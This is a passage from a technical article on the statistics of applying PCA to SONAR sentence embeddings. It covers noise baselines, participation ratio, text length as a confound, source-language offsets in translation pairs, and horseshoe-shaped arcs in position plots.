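Whether to scale the coordinates is more debatable. *Evaluating Unsupervised Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Pretrained Sentence Embeddings* (2024) describes PCA as starting with standardisation, which usually means centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation. This makes sense when the coordinates have different units, such as height and income. SONAR's coordinates all come from the same layer, and one that barely varies may hold little information, but standardising gives it the same weight as the others. Standardising also makes the result depend on the choice of axes, whereas PCA without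 scaling finds the same structure if the whole space is rotated. Leaving the coordinates unscaled is therefore a reasonable default, but a component that appears only with scaling, or only without it, may not be reliable.

Normalising divides each embedding by its length, leaving only its direction. This suits a study of cosine similarity, but it discards any information in the lengths, and a researcher who wants to decode a vector afterwards has to restore its length.

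Normalising embeddings after centring them can reverse a result. Liu and Shu re-encoded 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers received ideas from an AI system. In the raw embeddings, the stories written with one AI idea were more alike than those written without help. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean and normalised again, the effect reversed under all three encoders. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean, so their centred vectors were short, and normalising stretched them.

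Scaling centred embeddings to length 1 can make the most typical texts, which lie close together near the mean, look very different from each other. For example, the centred vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, but scaling them to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. Anyone who wants to use unit-length vectors can avoid this by normalising before centring and not again afterwards.

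### Which sentences enter

PCA describes the sentences in the sample, so changing the mixture changes the components. Suppose that a fraction q of the sentences are questions and the rest are statements, and that the two group means are a distance d apart. The difference between the groups contributes a variance of

q(1 − q)d²

along the line that joins the means. With equal numbers this is 0.25d². With 10% questions it is 0.09d², though SONAR encodes questions exactly as before. The same direction could be the second component in one sample and the tenth in another, so a component's rank says little about how important a property is to the model.

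### Counting the directions in use

The share of the first component says nothing about how the rest of the variance is distributed. The participation ratio summarises the whole set of eigenvalues in one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

PR equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so it is 1 when a single eigenvalue holds all the variance. For other spectra, it is a soft count of the directions in use.

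Suppose one eigenvalue is 10 and ninety others are 1. The eigenvalues sum to 100, so the first component holds 10% of the variance, ten times as much as any other, and stands out on a bar chart. But the squares of the eigenvalues sum to 100 + 90 = 190, so the participation ratio is 100²/190, or about 53. This high ratio reflects the data's variation in dozens of directions besides the first.

Other measures give different values for these eigenvalues. Effective rank, commonly defined as the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, is 79 here, and reaching 95% of the variance takes 86 components. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), which studied three sentence encoders on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, computed both the participation ratio and the 95% count. It is sensible to report more than one measure and to avoid comparing one study's effective rank with another's participation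 ratio.

The participation ratio is very sensitive to a single large eigenvalue. In the example, raising the eigenvalue of 10 to 100 lowers the ratio from 53 to 3.6, though the other ninety directions haven't changed. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the square of the first component's share of the variance, so DeBERTa's 32% share limits its ratio to at most 9.8 on the Reddit comments. A low value may therefore mean that one strong nuisance variable, such as text length, is masking a lot of other variation.

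It is also biased downwards in small samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for a table of data with P rows and Q columns:

1/PR(observed) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The formula assumes that the rows have about equal lengths, that the columns do too, and that all the quantities are large. For pure noise the last term vanishes, so 600 vectors of 1,024 random numbers have an observed participation ratio of about 378. Someone unaware of this might conclude that the noise had a 378-dimensional structure.

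The 1/Q term corrects for unobserved columns, such as neurons that an experimenter didn't record. A SONAR user has all 1,024 coordinates, so only the 1/P correction is needed. If SONAR's true participation ratio on some kind of text were 200, the estimate would be about 150 from 600 sentences and about 196 from 10,000. The usual calculation is biased because it includes products of a sentence's embedding with itself. Chun and colleagues provide an estimator that leaves those products out.

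### What noise alone produces

Random data also has a first principal component. Suppose that every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1, so that no direction is special and every true eigenvalue is 1. PCA on a finite sample picks the directions in which these particular points happen to spread most. With p coordinates and n vectors, both large, the largest sample eigenvalue is close to

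(1 + √(p/n))²

For pure noise with the same variance in every direction, the largest sample eigenvalue is about (1 + √(p/n))² times that variance, where p is the dimension and n is the number of vectors. This is the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes how the sample eigenvalues of pure noise spread out. For 600 vectors in 1,024 dimensions the factor is about 5.3, so the first component appears to have more than five times the variance that any direction really has. *On the overestimation of the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix* (2017) proves more generally that when the top true eigenvalue is not isolated from the others, the sample almost surely overestimates it as the dimension grows with p/n fixed.

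The effective sample size may be smaller than 600. The ARENA project used 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations, and a translation adds little new variation when SONAR embeds it close to the original. With 300 independent vectors, the formula gives 8.1.

A real direction needs enough variance to be distinguished from this noise. *Mathematics of Data Science* considers the case where one direction has variance 1 + β and all the others have variance 1. PCA can detect that direction only if β exceeds √(p/n). In an example with p = 500 dimensions and n = 1,000 points, the threshold is 0.71. The plots show one eigenvalue clearly larger than the rest at β = 1.5, but at β = 0.5 the eigenvalues look just like those of noise.

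For 600 embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the threshold is 1.31, so a direction needs more than 2.3 times the background variance to show up. A direction with 1.5 times the background would need more than 4,096 sentences. Near the threshold, PCA's component also matches the true direction poorly. At β = 2, the predicted cosine between them is only about 0.56.

These formulas assume that the background noise is equal in every direction, which isn't true of sentence embeddings. They are most useful for judging whether a sample is far too small.

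### Shuffling and resampling

Parallel analysis builds the noise baseline by shuffling the data. It randomly reassigns each coordinate's values among the sentences, shuffling each coordinate separately. This preserves each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. After repeating the shuffle and PCA perhaps 100 times, we check whether the first real eigenvalue exceeds at least 95 of the 100 shuffled first eigenvalues. We then compare the second real eigenvalue with the shuffled second ones, and so on until one fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) replaces the shuffles with a direct calculation of the largest eigenvalue expected from noise whose coordinates have the observed variances.

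Passing the test shows that the coordinates are correlated, but not that this particular component is a stable feature of the model. If the coordinates vary about equally, the first component of 600 shuffled embeddings holds roughly 5.3/1,024, or 0.5%, of the variance. If the unshuffled embeddings were spread evenly over 197 directions, the effective rank that Landau and colleagues reported for SONAR, the same formula would give their first component about 1.3%. That component would easily pass the test, even though no direction among the 197 is special.

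Resampling tests whether the first component is stable. The test splits the sentences at random into two halves, runs PCA on each, and takes the absolute cosine between the two first components, since a component's sign is arbitrary. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a typical absolute cosine of about 0.03, so a value of 0.9 over many splits means that the component doesn't depend on a few sentences. If the embeddings formed a featureless cloud, the component would point in a different direction in each half. As with held-out data, a sentence and its translation have to stay in the same half.

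Two components sometimes swap places or mix from one sample to the next. For roughly Gaussian data, the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is about λ√(2/n), or 6% of λ for 600 sentences, so when two eigenvalues differ by less than that, their order is unreliable. The plane that contains both components may still be stable, in which case it makes sense to compare planes across samples and avoid interpreting either axis by itself.

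Neither check can detect an unrepresentative sample, such as one written entirely by a single generator.

### How little a two-dimensional plot shows

In the plot by Janeiro and colleagues, OmniSONAR's singular values decay steadily out to about 800 dimensions, while those of every other model except SONAR drop earlier. The plot shows which models spread their variance more widely, but 800 is not a precise count of dimensions. They don't say whether they subtracted the mean or how many sentences they used from the FLORES development set, which has 997 in each language. If they used one language, sampling alone would cause much of the decline, because even 997 vectors of pure noise in 1,024 dimensions have eigenvalues ranging from about four times the true variance to almost zero. If they pooled many languages, the spectrum also reflects differences between languages. The comparison between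 models is more reliable, provided that all of them encoded the same sentences.

When variance is spread across many directions, a two-dimensional scatter plot shows little of it. If 800 directions shared the variance equally, the first two components would show 0.25% of it. Real spectra are less even. In Liu and Shu's centred data, the first component of each sentence encoder held 3–4% of the variance, so the first two together held at most 8%. The first ten held 21–23%.

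A plot that shows 8% of the variance leaves out 92% of the average squared distance between sentences. Two sentences at the same spot in the plot would typically be about 96% (√0.92) as far apart in the embedding space as two sentences picked at random, so being close in the plot is almost no evidence that they are close in the space.

Distance in a PCA plot is more trustworthy than closeness, because projecting points onto a plane can shrink the distances between them but never increase them. If the plot shows a clear gap between two clusters, the sampled points are also separated in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be perfectly separable along a direction with too little variance to appear in the first two components.

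Adding a few more components does not help much. A common rule for choosing how many to keep is to look for an "elbow" in the plot of eigenvalues, where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keep the components before it. *Mathematics of Data Science* tries this on images of handwritten digits and finds no well-defined elbow, as often happens in practice. A steady decay like OmniSONAR's gives even less reason to cut at any particular point. The axes of a PCA plot should at least show the share of variance each one explains, so that readers know how much the plot leaves out.

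### Text length as a hidden variable

Almost any two groups of sentences differ in length. In SONAR, token count accounts for 91% of the variance in coordinate 654, which *SPARTA* singled out, and shorter texts have higher values there.

The 790 texts came from ReasonSeg, a set of queries about images. *SPARTA* reported the coordinate most strongly correlated with length. Choosing the strongest of 1,024 coordinates inflates the correlation, but this hardly matters here, because the largest correlation over 790 texts would be only around 0.12 if length were unrelated to every coordinate. A bigger concern is that ReasonSeg mixes short fragments with complete sentences, so the coordinate might partly track whether a text is a full sentence. Testing queries of one grammatical form but different lengths would separate the two explanations.

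The baseline in *SPARTA* suggests that information about length is spread throughout the embedding, although the paper interprets the result as length having its own separate coordinate. The random coordinates had an average absolute correlation of 0.20 with length, whereas unrelated coordinates would average about 0.03. Deleting coordinate 654 therefore wouldn't remove the length information.

An average correlation with length of 0.20 and a spread of 0.14 give an average squared correlation of 0.20² + 0.14², or about 0.06. If the coordinates vary about equally, length explains roughly 6% of all the variance in these embeddings. A straight-line effect of length lies along a single direction, so the first principal component would have to explain at least that much. This would fit Landau and colleagues' finding that SONAR's leading components correlate strongly with sentence length.

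Length does not behave the same way in every model. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) checked 368 coordinates of another embedding model over 4,410 examples and found no strong correlation with length in any coordinate or principal component. It concludes that the hypothesis of no correlation in any coordinate can't be rejected. But the correlations with relative length had a standard deviation of about 0.2, while chance would produce only 0.015 for 4,410 independent examples. The results are more consistent with many weak correlations, none of them dominant, than with no correlation at all.

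Liu and Shu tested length more directly by cutting the same 20,000 comments to between 10 and 150 words. Under DeBERTa, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 as they got longer, and under BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. In their main data, mpnet's length signal was in directions 6 to 20, so checking only the first component would have missed it.

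Cutting a text also removes content. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that some effects attributed to length come from pooling and from changes of meaning within longer texts. Its experiments include repeating a sentence 2, 5 or 10 times, which adds length without adding a new topic. The same test would work on SONAR, though a sentence repeated ten times is unusual text and the encoder may produce unusual embeddings for it.

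### Removing length

A correlation between length and each component's scores shows where the problem is. To remove the straight-line effect of length, fit a regression to every coordinate at once. Let ℓᵢ be the number of tokens in sentence i, ℓ̄ the average number, and m the mean embedding. The slope is a vector of 1,024 numbers:

b = Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)(zᵢ − m) / Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²

Each number in b is the average change in one coordinate per extra token. The residual is what remains of an embedding after subtracting the part that its length predicts:

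eᵢ = zᵢ − m − (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) b

Suppose a coordinate falls by 0.001 per token and the average sentence has 12 tokens. A sentence with 20 tokens should be 0.008 below the mean in that coordinate, so the correction adds 0.008 back. PCA then runs on the residuals, which have zero correlation with length along every direction. The share of total variance that the correction removed is worth reporting. Held-out sentences should be corrected with the m, ℓ̄ and b estimated from the original sentences.

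A straight-line fit can miss part of the effect of length. After Liu and Shu centred and renormalised the DeBERTa embeddings, average similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments each occupied their own region of the embedding space. One remedy is to add log ℓ or ℓ² to the regression. Another is to split the sentences into narrow length bands and analyse each separately, much as Liu and Shu did for their corrected results.

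Liu and Shu also used a placebo test that carries over well to PCA plots. An earlier study had found that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberal users' comments changed much less. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month, and the placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and the similarity measure had tracked their length. For a PCA plot in which questions and statements form two clusters, the equivalent test is to replace each sentence with a random one of the same length from the pooled set and plot again. If the clusters remain, length is enough to explain them.

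Regression can also remove too much. If all the questions in a sample are short and all the statements are long, subtracting the effect of length will also remove most of the difference between questions and statements. The only remedy is to add short statements and long questions to the sample.

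## Finding the source language in an embedding

A sentence and its translation should mean nearly the same thing, so a difference between their embeddings that recurs across many translation pairs may reflect the source language. Source language is one of the simplest properties to look for in SONAR because such pairs are easy to obtain. Showing that the difference is due to language is harder, and showing that the decoder uses it is harder still.

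### The English–Spanish experiment

The ARENA project used its roughly 300 generated English sentences and their Spanish translations to test whether SONAR's embeddings store only meaning. The decoder can turn an embedding from any language into text in any other, so it may not need to know the source language. But the project also gives an example where knowing it would help. "I'm a bit blue" usually means the speaker is sad, but the literal Spanish version, "Estoy algo azul", doesn't. A decoder that knew the source language could translate the English sentence better.

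The author first decoded each embedding into the other language. The outputs didn't always match the expected translations word for word, but they kept the meaning very well.

The author then compared the vectors. The English and Spanish embeddings of a sentence were always closer together than two embeddings picked at random. In a PCA of all the embeddings, the second component clearly separated English from Spanish. The first corresponded to something else, which the author did not identify. The offset vectors from each English embedding to its Spanish partner were almost parallel and almost equal in length. Adding the mean offset to English embeddings made them "basically identical" to their Spanish partners. Decoding the shifted embeddings gave the same text as before.

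The write-up gives no cosines, distances or shares of variance, so it is unclear how close to parallel the "almost parallel" offsets are. The average cosine between the offsets of different pairs would help. If the offsets have equal length and their average cosine is c, adding the mean offset leaves a fraction 1 − c of the squared distance between paired embeddings. At c = 0.9, that is 10% of the squared distance, or about 32% of the distance. The paired embeddings were already close before the shift, so the distance after it means little without the distance before. The mean offset should also be computed from different pairs than those used to test it.

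### Content, offset and remainder

A simple model of these results writes the embedding of sentence s in language L as a sum:

z(s, L) = m + c(s) + o(L) + r(s, L)

Here m is the overall mean, c(s) is the content that all translations share, and o(L) is an offset that is the same for every sentence in the language. The remainder r(s, L) is whatever is peculiar to this sentence in this language. Subtracting the English embedding from the Spanish one cancels the mean and the content:

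z(s, Spanish) − z(s, English) = d + r(s, Spanish) − r(s, English), where d = o(Spanish) − o(English)

If the remainders are small, every pair has nearly the same offset d, as the ARENA author observed. If they are large, the offsets point in different directions, and no single vector converts English embeddings into Spanish ones.

The variance that d adds to a PCA depends on the mixture of sentences, as it did for questions and statements. If p is the share of Spanish sentences, the overall mean lies p‖d‖ from the English group and (1 − p)‖d‖ from the Spanish one, so the variance between the groups is

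(1 − p)(p‖d‖)² + p((1 − p)‖d‖)² = p(1 − p)‖d‖²

This formula explains how a difference smaller than any difference between sentences can still produce the second principal component. Suppose d is a fifth as long as the typical distance between two sentences in the same language. If V is the total variance of the content, the typical squared distance is 2V, so ‖d‖² is 0.04 × 2V, or 0.08V. With equal numbers of English and Spanish sentences, the offset adds 0.25 × 0.08V = 0.02V, about 2% of the total. This 2% lies along a single direction, while the content variance is spread over many. If content varied equally in 197 directions (the effective rank that Landau and colleagues reported for SONAR), each would hold about 0.5% of the variance, and language would be the first principal component. In real data, some content directions have more variance than others, and text length may have more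 than language.

When only 2% of the sentences are Spanish, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0196, nearly thirteenfold. The language direction then adds only 0.16% of the variance, less than a third of what each content direction has. It disappears from a two-dimensional plot, though the embeddings still contain it. The ARENA sample was half Spanish, which maximizes the offset's variance, so the offset ranks second partly because of how the sample was designed.

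Pairing matters even when the languages are known and PCA isn't needed. If 12 of 600 sentences are Spanish and on unrelated subjects, the difference between the two group means contains d plus an error from the subjects of those 12 sentences. The error's squared length is about V/12, or 0.083V, which makes it as long as the offset. Translation pairs cancel the content, so 12 pairs would give a good estimate if the offsets are as parallel as the ARENA author reports.

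### Why the decoded text did not change

An embedding can contain information that the decoder doesn't use. If a classifier can tell English embeddings from Spanish ones, the embeddings contain language information. Showing that the decoder uses it requires changing only that information and seeing the output change. The ARENA project found that the embeddings contained language information but saw no sign that the decoder used it.

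SONAR's training may explain both results. The distance loss pulls the embeddings of translations together, but the encoder is also trained on the translation and denoising losses, so the best compromise may leave a small gap. Even a slight benefit to decoding could outweigh the penalty for this gap, because SONAR's vectors are only about 0.24 long, if the estimate from their standard deviation is right. An offset a fifth of that length would add about 0.0002 to the total loss, even if the distance loss summed the squared differences over all coordinates instead of averaging them.

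When Duquenne and colleagues added autoencoding to the training, the embeddings of different languages moved further apart, which is some evidence that encoding the source language is useful. One possible reason is that the decoder's language token sets the output language but doesn't indicate whether the task is to translate or to copy. If the embedding also encodes the source language, the decoder can distinguish the two tasks.

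The decoder's insensitivity to the mean offset may come from its fine-tuning with random interpolation decoding, which trained it to give the same output for points on the line between the embeddings of two translations. Adding the offset to an English embedding moves it roughly along such a line.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged, so one could decode the same shifted embeddings with the decoder from before fine-tuning and the one from after. If the shift doesn't change either decoder's output, interpolation training isn't necessary for the effect, and the translation loss alone may be enough.

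A result from OmniSONAR is indirectly relevant. To extend the model to thousands of languages, Janeiro and colleagues trained a new encoder to imitate an older one. For the 200 original languages, they compared three targets: the old embedding of the source sentence, the old embedding of its translation, and the midpoint between them. The midpoint gave the best translations on FLORES, with a chrF++ score of 56.0, compared with 55.8 for the source and 55.3 for the translation. Since they used the old decoder, points between translations evidently decode well in that model too. However, the differences are small, and they didn't shift any embeddings by a language offset.

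The simplest explanation is that the shift was too short to matter. In Pochinkov's informal test, SONAR's output did not break down until random noise reached about half the length of the vector. If the English–Spanish offset is much shorter than that, a random vector of the same length might also leave the text unchanged, and the ARENA result would not be evidence of anything specific to language. The ARENA test lacks this control. Adding the offset two, five and ten times over, and subtracting it, would also help, because these steps move the vector outside the range between translations on which the decoder trained.

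Idioms would be a more sensitive test than ordinary sentences, whose meaning is clear in any language. One could encode "I'm a bit blue", add the English-to-Spanish offset and decode into French. If the meaning of the French changes from sadness to the colour, the decoder uses the source language to interpret the phrase. If the French still means sadness, the encoder had probably already resolved the meaning. The test works only if the original embedding decodes as sadness.

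### Length, style and the effects of translation

The two groups in the ARENA sample differ in more than language. The Spanish sentences may have more tokens, for example, and *SPARTA* found a coordinate in SONAR that follows token count closely. A regression on the pairs can separate this from language. If Δℓᵢ is the number of extra tokens in the Spanish version of sentence i, and dᵢ is that pair's offset, fit

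dᵢ = a + Δℓᵢ b + eᵢ

The vector a is the offset expected when both versions have the same number of tokens. If length differences fully explained the offset, a would be close to zero, and the offset would reverse wherever the Spanish version was shorter. The offsets in the ARENA data are almost equal, which is evidence against this explanation unless the length differences were also almost equal.

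Style is harder to rule out, because the generator may write more formally in Spanish than in English. One check is to rewrite English sentences more formally and measure the cosine between the resulting change in their embeddings and the language offset. Another is to estimate the offset separately from two generators, or from two topics, and see whether the estimates agree. If an offset works on sentences about cooking but not on sentences about football, it reflects the sentences used to estimate it more than the language.

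Every Spanish sentence in the sample is also a translation of an English original. Translated text tends to differ from text written from scratch, for example by following the word order of the original. Let t be the effect of being a translation. Measured from English to Spanish, the average offset is d + t for English originals with Spanish translations and d − t for Spanish originals with English translations. The average of the two is d, and half their difference is t. FLORES-200 supplies only the first kind of pair, because its translators worked from English originals.

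SONAR's encoder receives a language token along with the text, which allows another test. A researcher could encode English text with the Spanish token and check whether the embedding moves by the offset d. If it does, the offset reflects the language token more than the words. If the language token acts mostly through its own output vector, which is one of the n vectors that mean pooling averages, its effect would shrink as 1/n, and a 20-token sentence would have half the offset of a 10-token one.

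### Three or more languages

The ARENA author left open whether a third language would lie in a direction perpendicular to the English–Spanish one, whether Portuguese would resemble Spanish, and whether Mandarin would be easier to separate. If English, Spanish and French are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the offsets from English to the other two meet at 60° (a cosine of 0.5) rather than at a right angle. The offsets from English to Spanish and Portuguese therefore suggest that the two languages are alike only if their cosine exceeds 0.5. If the offsets from English to every language were nearly parallel, they might represent "translated" or "not English" instead of any particular language.

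The mean embeddings of K languages span at most K − 1 dimensions once their average is subtracted, just as two points lie on a line and three on a plane. The centered means sum to zero, so the others determine the last one. Related languages might need fewer dimensions, for instance if the means of all the Romance languages lay along one line.

Adding languages also lowers the variance along each language direction. If K languages are equally common and every pair is a distance D apart, each of the K − 1 directions has variance D²/(2K). For two languages this is D²/4, as before. For fifteen it is D²/30, which in the example above is 0.27% of the content variance instead of 2%. The total variance due to language nearly doubles, to 3.7%, but it is spread over 14 directions, and a two-dimensional plot might show none of them.

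Two recent studies looked for such directions in ordinary language models, which have no bottleneck like SONAR's. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) embedded 1,500 sentences in 15 languages and subtracted the average embedding of each sentence's translations from the embedding of each version. This removes the shared content, so the main directions in what remains should encode language. They deleted these directions while the model was computing its embeddings and tested the resulting embeddings on English tasks such as search and classification. The score peaked when they deleted about 14 directions, one fewer than the number of languages, and fell as they deleted more.

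| Directions deleted (LLaMA-2-7B) | English tasks | Matching translations (FLORES) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8 | 25.4 |
| Random | 46.8 | 24.9 |
| From language means | 50.0 | 40.9 |
| From shuffled pairs | 52.3 | 44.3 |
| From true translation pairs | 54.6 | 49.4 |

The random control shows that the benefit depends on which directions are deleted, and true pairs worked better than shuffled ones. But the gain on English tasks is hard to explain by language alone, since all English texts have the same language offset. Deleting a large component that the texts share may improve cosine similarities much as centring does.

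Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the additive model more directly. They used mathematics problems in eleven languages, whose means span at most ten dimensions, and measured how much of the difference between two translations lies in that space. For a difference v and perpendicular unit directions u₁ to u₁₀, the captured share is

[(u₁ · v)² + … + (u₁₀ · v)²] / ‖v‖²

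In the four models tested, this share was lowest in the middle layers, where it fell to between 24% and 45%. It would be nearly 100% if the differences were pure language offsets. In one model, using 100 directions instead of 10, all chosen from differences within problems, raised the share from 48% to 74%. So in these models much of the difference between translations varies from sentence to sentence. In two of the four models, a control that used no language labels, the ten directions of greatest overall variance, captured slightly more than the language means did.

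The same calculation on SONAR would quantify "almost parallel". Unlike the training of these language models, SONAR's training pulls the embeddings of translations together, so the share could well be higher for SONAR, but the ARENA write-up doesn't include the figures needed to check this.

### Tests that a language offset can pass

SONAR's low error on xsim doesn't show that it discards the source language. In xsim, a Spanish sentence s searches only among English sentences. Ignoring the remainders, its squared distance to an English sentence t is

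‖c(s) − c(t)‖² + ‖d‖² + 2 d · (c(s) − c(t))

If the offset is perpendicular to the content directions, the last term is zero. The middle term is the same for every English sentence, so the length of d does not affect the ranking. The argument is exact for distance but only approximate for the cosine similarity that xsim uses.

Searching several languages at once is a better test, because the offset between languages doesn't separate the query from candidates in its own language. Lin and colleagues compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. In embeddings from LLaMA-2-7B, the unrelated sentence was closer than the translation 36.2% of the time. The ARENA author reports no such case in SONAR, but tested far fewer sentences and only one pair of languages.

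Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, studied how the language signal affects search with multilingual-e5-large, an embedding model without a decoder. Each query had correct answers in ten languages, all in one pool. For Chinese queries, the top 20 results included an average of 17.0 wrong results in Chinese and 0.4 in the other nine languages combined. After they used a sparse autoencoder to suppress parts of the embedding associated with language, the averages were 5.3 and 7.9. The ranking score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.34 to 0.69 for Chinese queries, but only from 0.274 to 0.277 for Russian. Removing the directions in which embeddings vary most, without using language labels, raised the average score over all languages only from 0.536 to 0.539. In this model, the language signal can seriously harm search results, and it is not simply the directions of greatest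 variation. Nobody appears to have run a mixed-language search of this kind on SONAR.

A language offset also need not affect a classifier. Janeiro and colleagues trained a topic classifier on French sentences and applied it to 199 other languages. With OmniSONAR embeddings, the average accuracy was 99.4% of the accuracy on French, compared with 92.3% for SONAR. This means topic is encoded in much the same way across languages. But a linear classifier computes w · z + b from an embedding z, and a language offset changes the result only to the extent that it lies along w, so an offset perpendicular to the topic directions would have no effect, whatever its length.

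SONAR's shortfall may have little to do with offsets. It reached 96.2% on the 80 languages that all the compared models support, so much of the loss comes from the other languages, many of which have little training data. Subtracting each language's mean embedding before classification would help to show whether the shortfall comes from offsets, in which case accuracy should recover, or from SONAR representing content less well in those languages.

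*FLiP* (2026), which uses a linear model to extract keywords from embeddings, found a difference of the second kind in SONAR. A model trained on English worked well on German and French, but one trained on German or French showed a significant gap between its own language and English. A constant offset can't easily explain this, because it would be the same length in both directions. *FLiP* suggests that the non-English embeddings may be slightly degraded, which in the additive model would be a difference in the content or the remainder.

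### Related languages and embedding plots in OmniSONAR

Janeiro and colleagues also studied languages that the encoders were not trained on. They trained encoders on increasing numbers of languages and tested them on Bible translations in 1,560 languages. When they added languages in order of how much data was available, the xsim error on the unseen group with the least data fell from about 60% to 40%. When they added whole language families, error on unseen families fell by only 2 to 5 points. They attributed the difference to shared words and grammar, since the well-resourced languages include relatives of the poorly resourced ones.

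Adding unrelated language families hurt translation quality more than it hurt xsim. A sentence's embedding can apparently be close to that of its translation and still lack the detail needed to rebuild the sentence.

A smaller experiment on speech left out ten languages that resemble ones in the training set. Excluding them lowered the score for translation into English from 29.4 to 27.1 for Asturian, a close relative of Spanish, and from 34.4 to 7.2 for Maltese. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the encoder maps an unseen language to the region of a close neighbour. This is plausible, but a translation score doesn't show where an embedding lies. Comparing the mean embeddings of Asturian and Spanish would test the idea more directly.

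They also plotted 500 FLORES sentences in 20 languages with UMAP, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that neighbours in the full space mostly stay neighbours. In every model they plotted, translations of the same sentence clustered together. Lin and colleagues plotted their LLaMA-2 embeddings with a similar method, t-SNE, and found clusters by language instead. This difference fits the other evidence that models trained on translations place them much closer together.

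One embedding space can produce both the UMAP clusters and the ARENA plot, in which English and Spanish formed separate groups. If the offset is a fifth of the typical distance between sentences, a sentence's nearest neighbours are mostly its translations, so UMAP places them together. PCA instead finds directions that many points share, such as a short offset repeated across 300 pairs. Janeiro and colleagues warn that such plots can mislead, and they use them only to illustrate their measured results.

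A second UMAP plot shows a sentence about a footballer who scored 403 goals in 468 appearances, along with its translations and some near-miss versions. Only OmniSONAR placed the near misses outside the cluster of translations. This single example is consistent with OmniSONAR's low xsim++ error.

### Removing language and seeing what changes

Removing the language directions doesn't necessarily remove the language information. Punglia and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify which of eleven languages a problem was in, then removed the ten directions spanned by the language means. In three of the four models, the probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, but a new probe trained on the edited activations was right more than 99.7% of the time. The original probe had relied on the removed directions, while the rest of the activation still contained enough information to identify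 the language.

Part of the reason may be that they estimated the directions on one set of problems and ran the probes on another. If the eleven language means coincided exactly on the second set, a linear probe would have no consistent difference between languages to learn from. Its near-perfect accuracy implies that the means still differed there, in directions that the estimates from the first set did not capture. Similarly, a SONAR English–Spanish offset estimated from 300 short generated sentences may not remove the language from embeddings of news reports.

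They then edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved problems. Partly removing ten language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of answers in the right language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Completely removing a single direction in the middle layers instead raised that combined share from 62.6% to 64.2%.

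Qwen's output language changed because the model has to infer from its input which language to write in. SONAR's decoder receives a token that sets the output language, so it needs any information about the source language in the embedding much less.

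## Tracing word position and the arcs that PCA draws

SONAR averages its token vectors, so word order is preserved only if the encoder has already recorded it in those vectors. The ARENA project used its underscore strings to look for this information.

### One word in a row of fillers

The author put the word "dog" in a row of identical filler tokens (underscores) and moved it right one slot at a time, so "dog _ _ _ _ _" became "_ dog _ _ _ _" and so on. Only the word's position changed. In a PCA plot, the embeddings for about 20 positions formed an arc, which the author also calls a circular pattern. The embeddings for "cat" and "speak" formed their own curves in the same plot. Each different filler token also produced a different arc.

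Consecutive embeddings lay closer together at later positions. The author found this reasonable, since the exact slot matters less in a very long string. The shrinking distance may also be related to the misplaced and missing words in strings of more than about 30 tokens. If the steps between positions keep shrinking, the decoder will eventually confuse neighbouring slots. Missing words are more likely to result from averaging, because each token in a 30-token string contributes only a thirtieth of the embedding. To separate the two causes, one could keep "dog" in the third slot and add more and more filler after it. Any errors would then come from the length of the string rather than a late position.

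The write-up doesn't give the lengths of the plotted strings or specify whether they were all the same. If the strings got longer as the word moved to later positions, the arc would partly reflect length, which SONAR encodes strongly.

### Why PCA bends ordered points

PCA bends almost any ordered set of points into a curve, because the scores on two components are always uncorrelated. If the first component rises steadily with position, the second can't also rise or fall steadily, since the two would then be correlated. The second has to turn around at least once, and a single turn gives an arc. An arc alone therefore doesn't show two separate facts about the model, with the first component tracking position and the second tracking, say, distance from the middle of the string.

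When each point resembles its neighbours, the components also tend to have a particular form. The first is half a wave, running from a peak to a trough, and the second is a full wave. In symbols, let t run from 0 to π along the row of slots, with

x = cos(t) and y = cos(2t).

The points start at (1, 1), pass through (0, −1) and end at (−1, 1). Since cos(2t) = 2cos²(t) − 1, they lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. The second coordinate therefore adds no information to the first.

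Statisticians have known such curves for decades as "horseshoes". Archaeologists found them when ordering artifacts by date, and ecologists when ordering sites by altitude or distance from water. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out why they appear, using votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between two members by how often the pair disagreed over 669 votes, and mapped 401 members with multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

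Their model places the members of one party at equal intervals along a straight line. If the method had the exact distances, it would return the line. But they assume that only short distances are reliable, so they replace each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off as d grows. The straight line then comes out as a horseshoe. For a member at position s on the line, with s between 0 and 1, the two coordinates are approximately proportional to

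sin(3.67(s − ½)) and cos(6.39(s − ½)).

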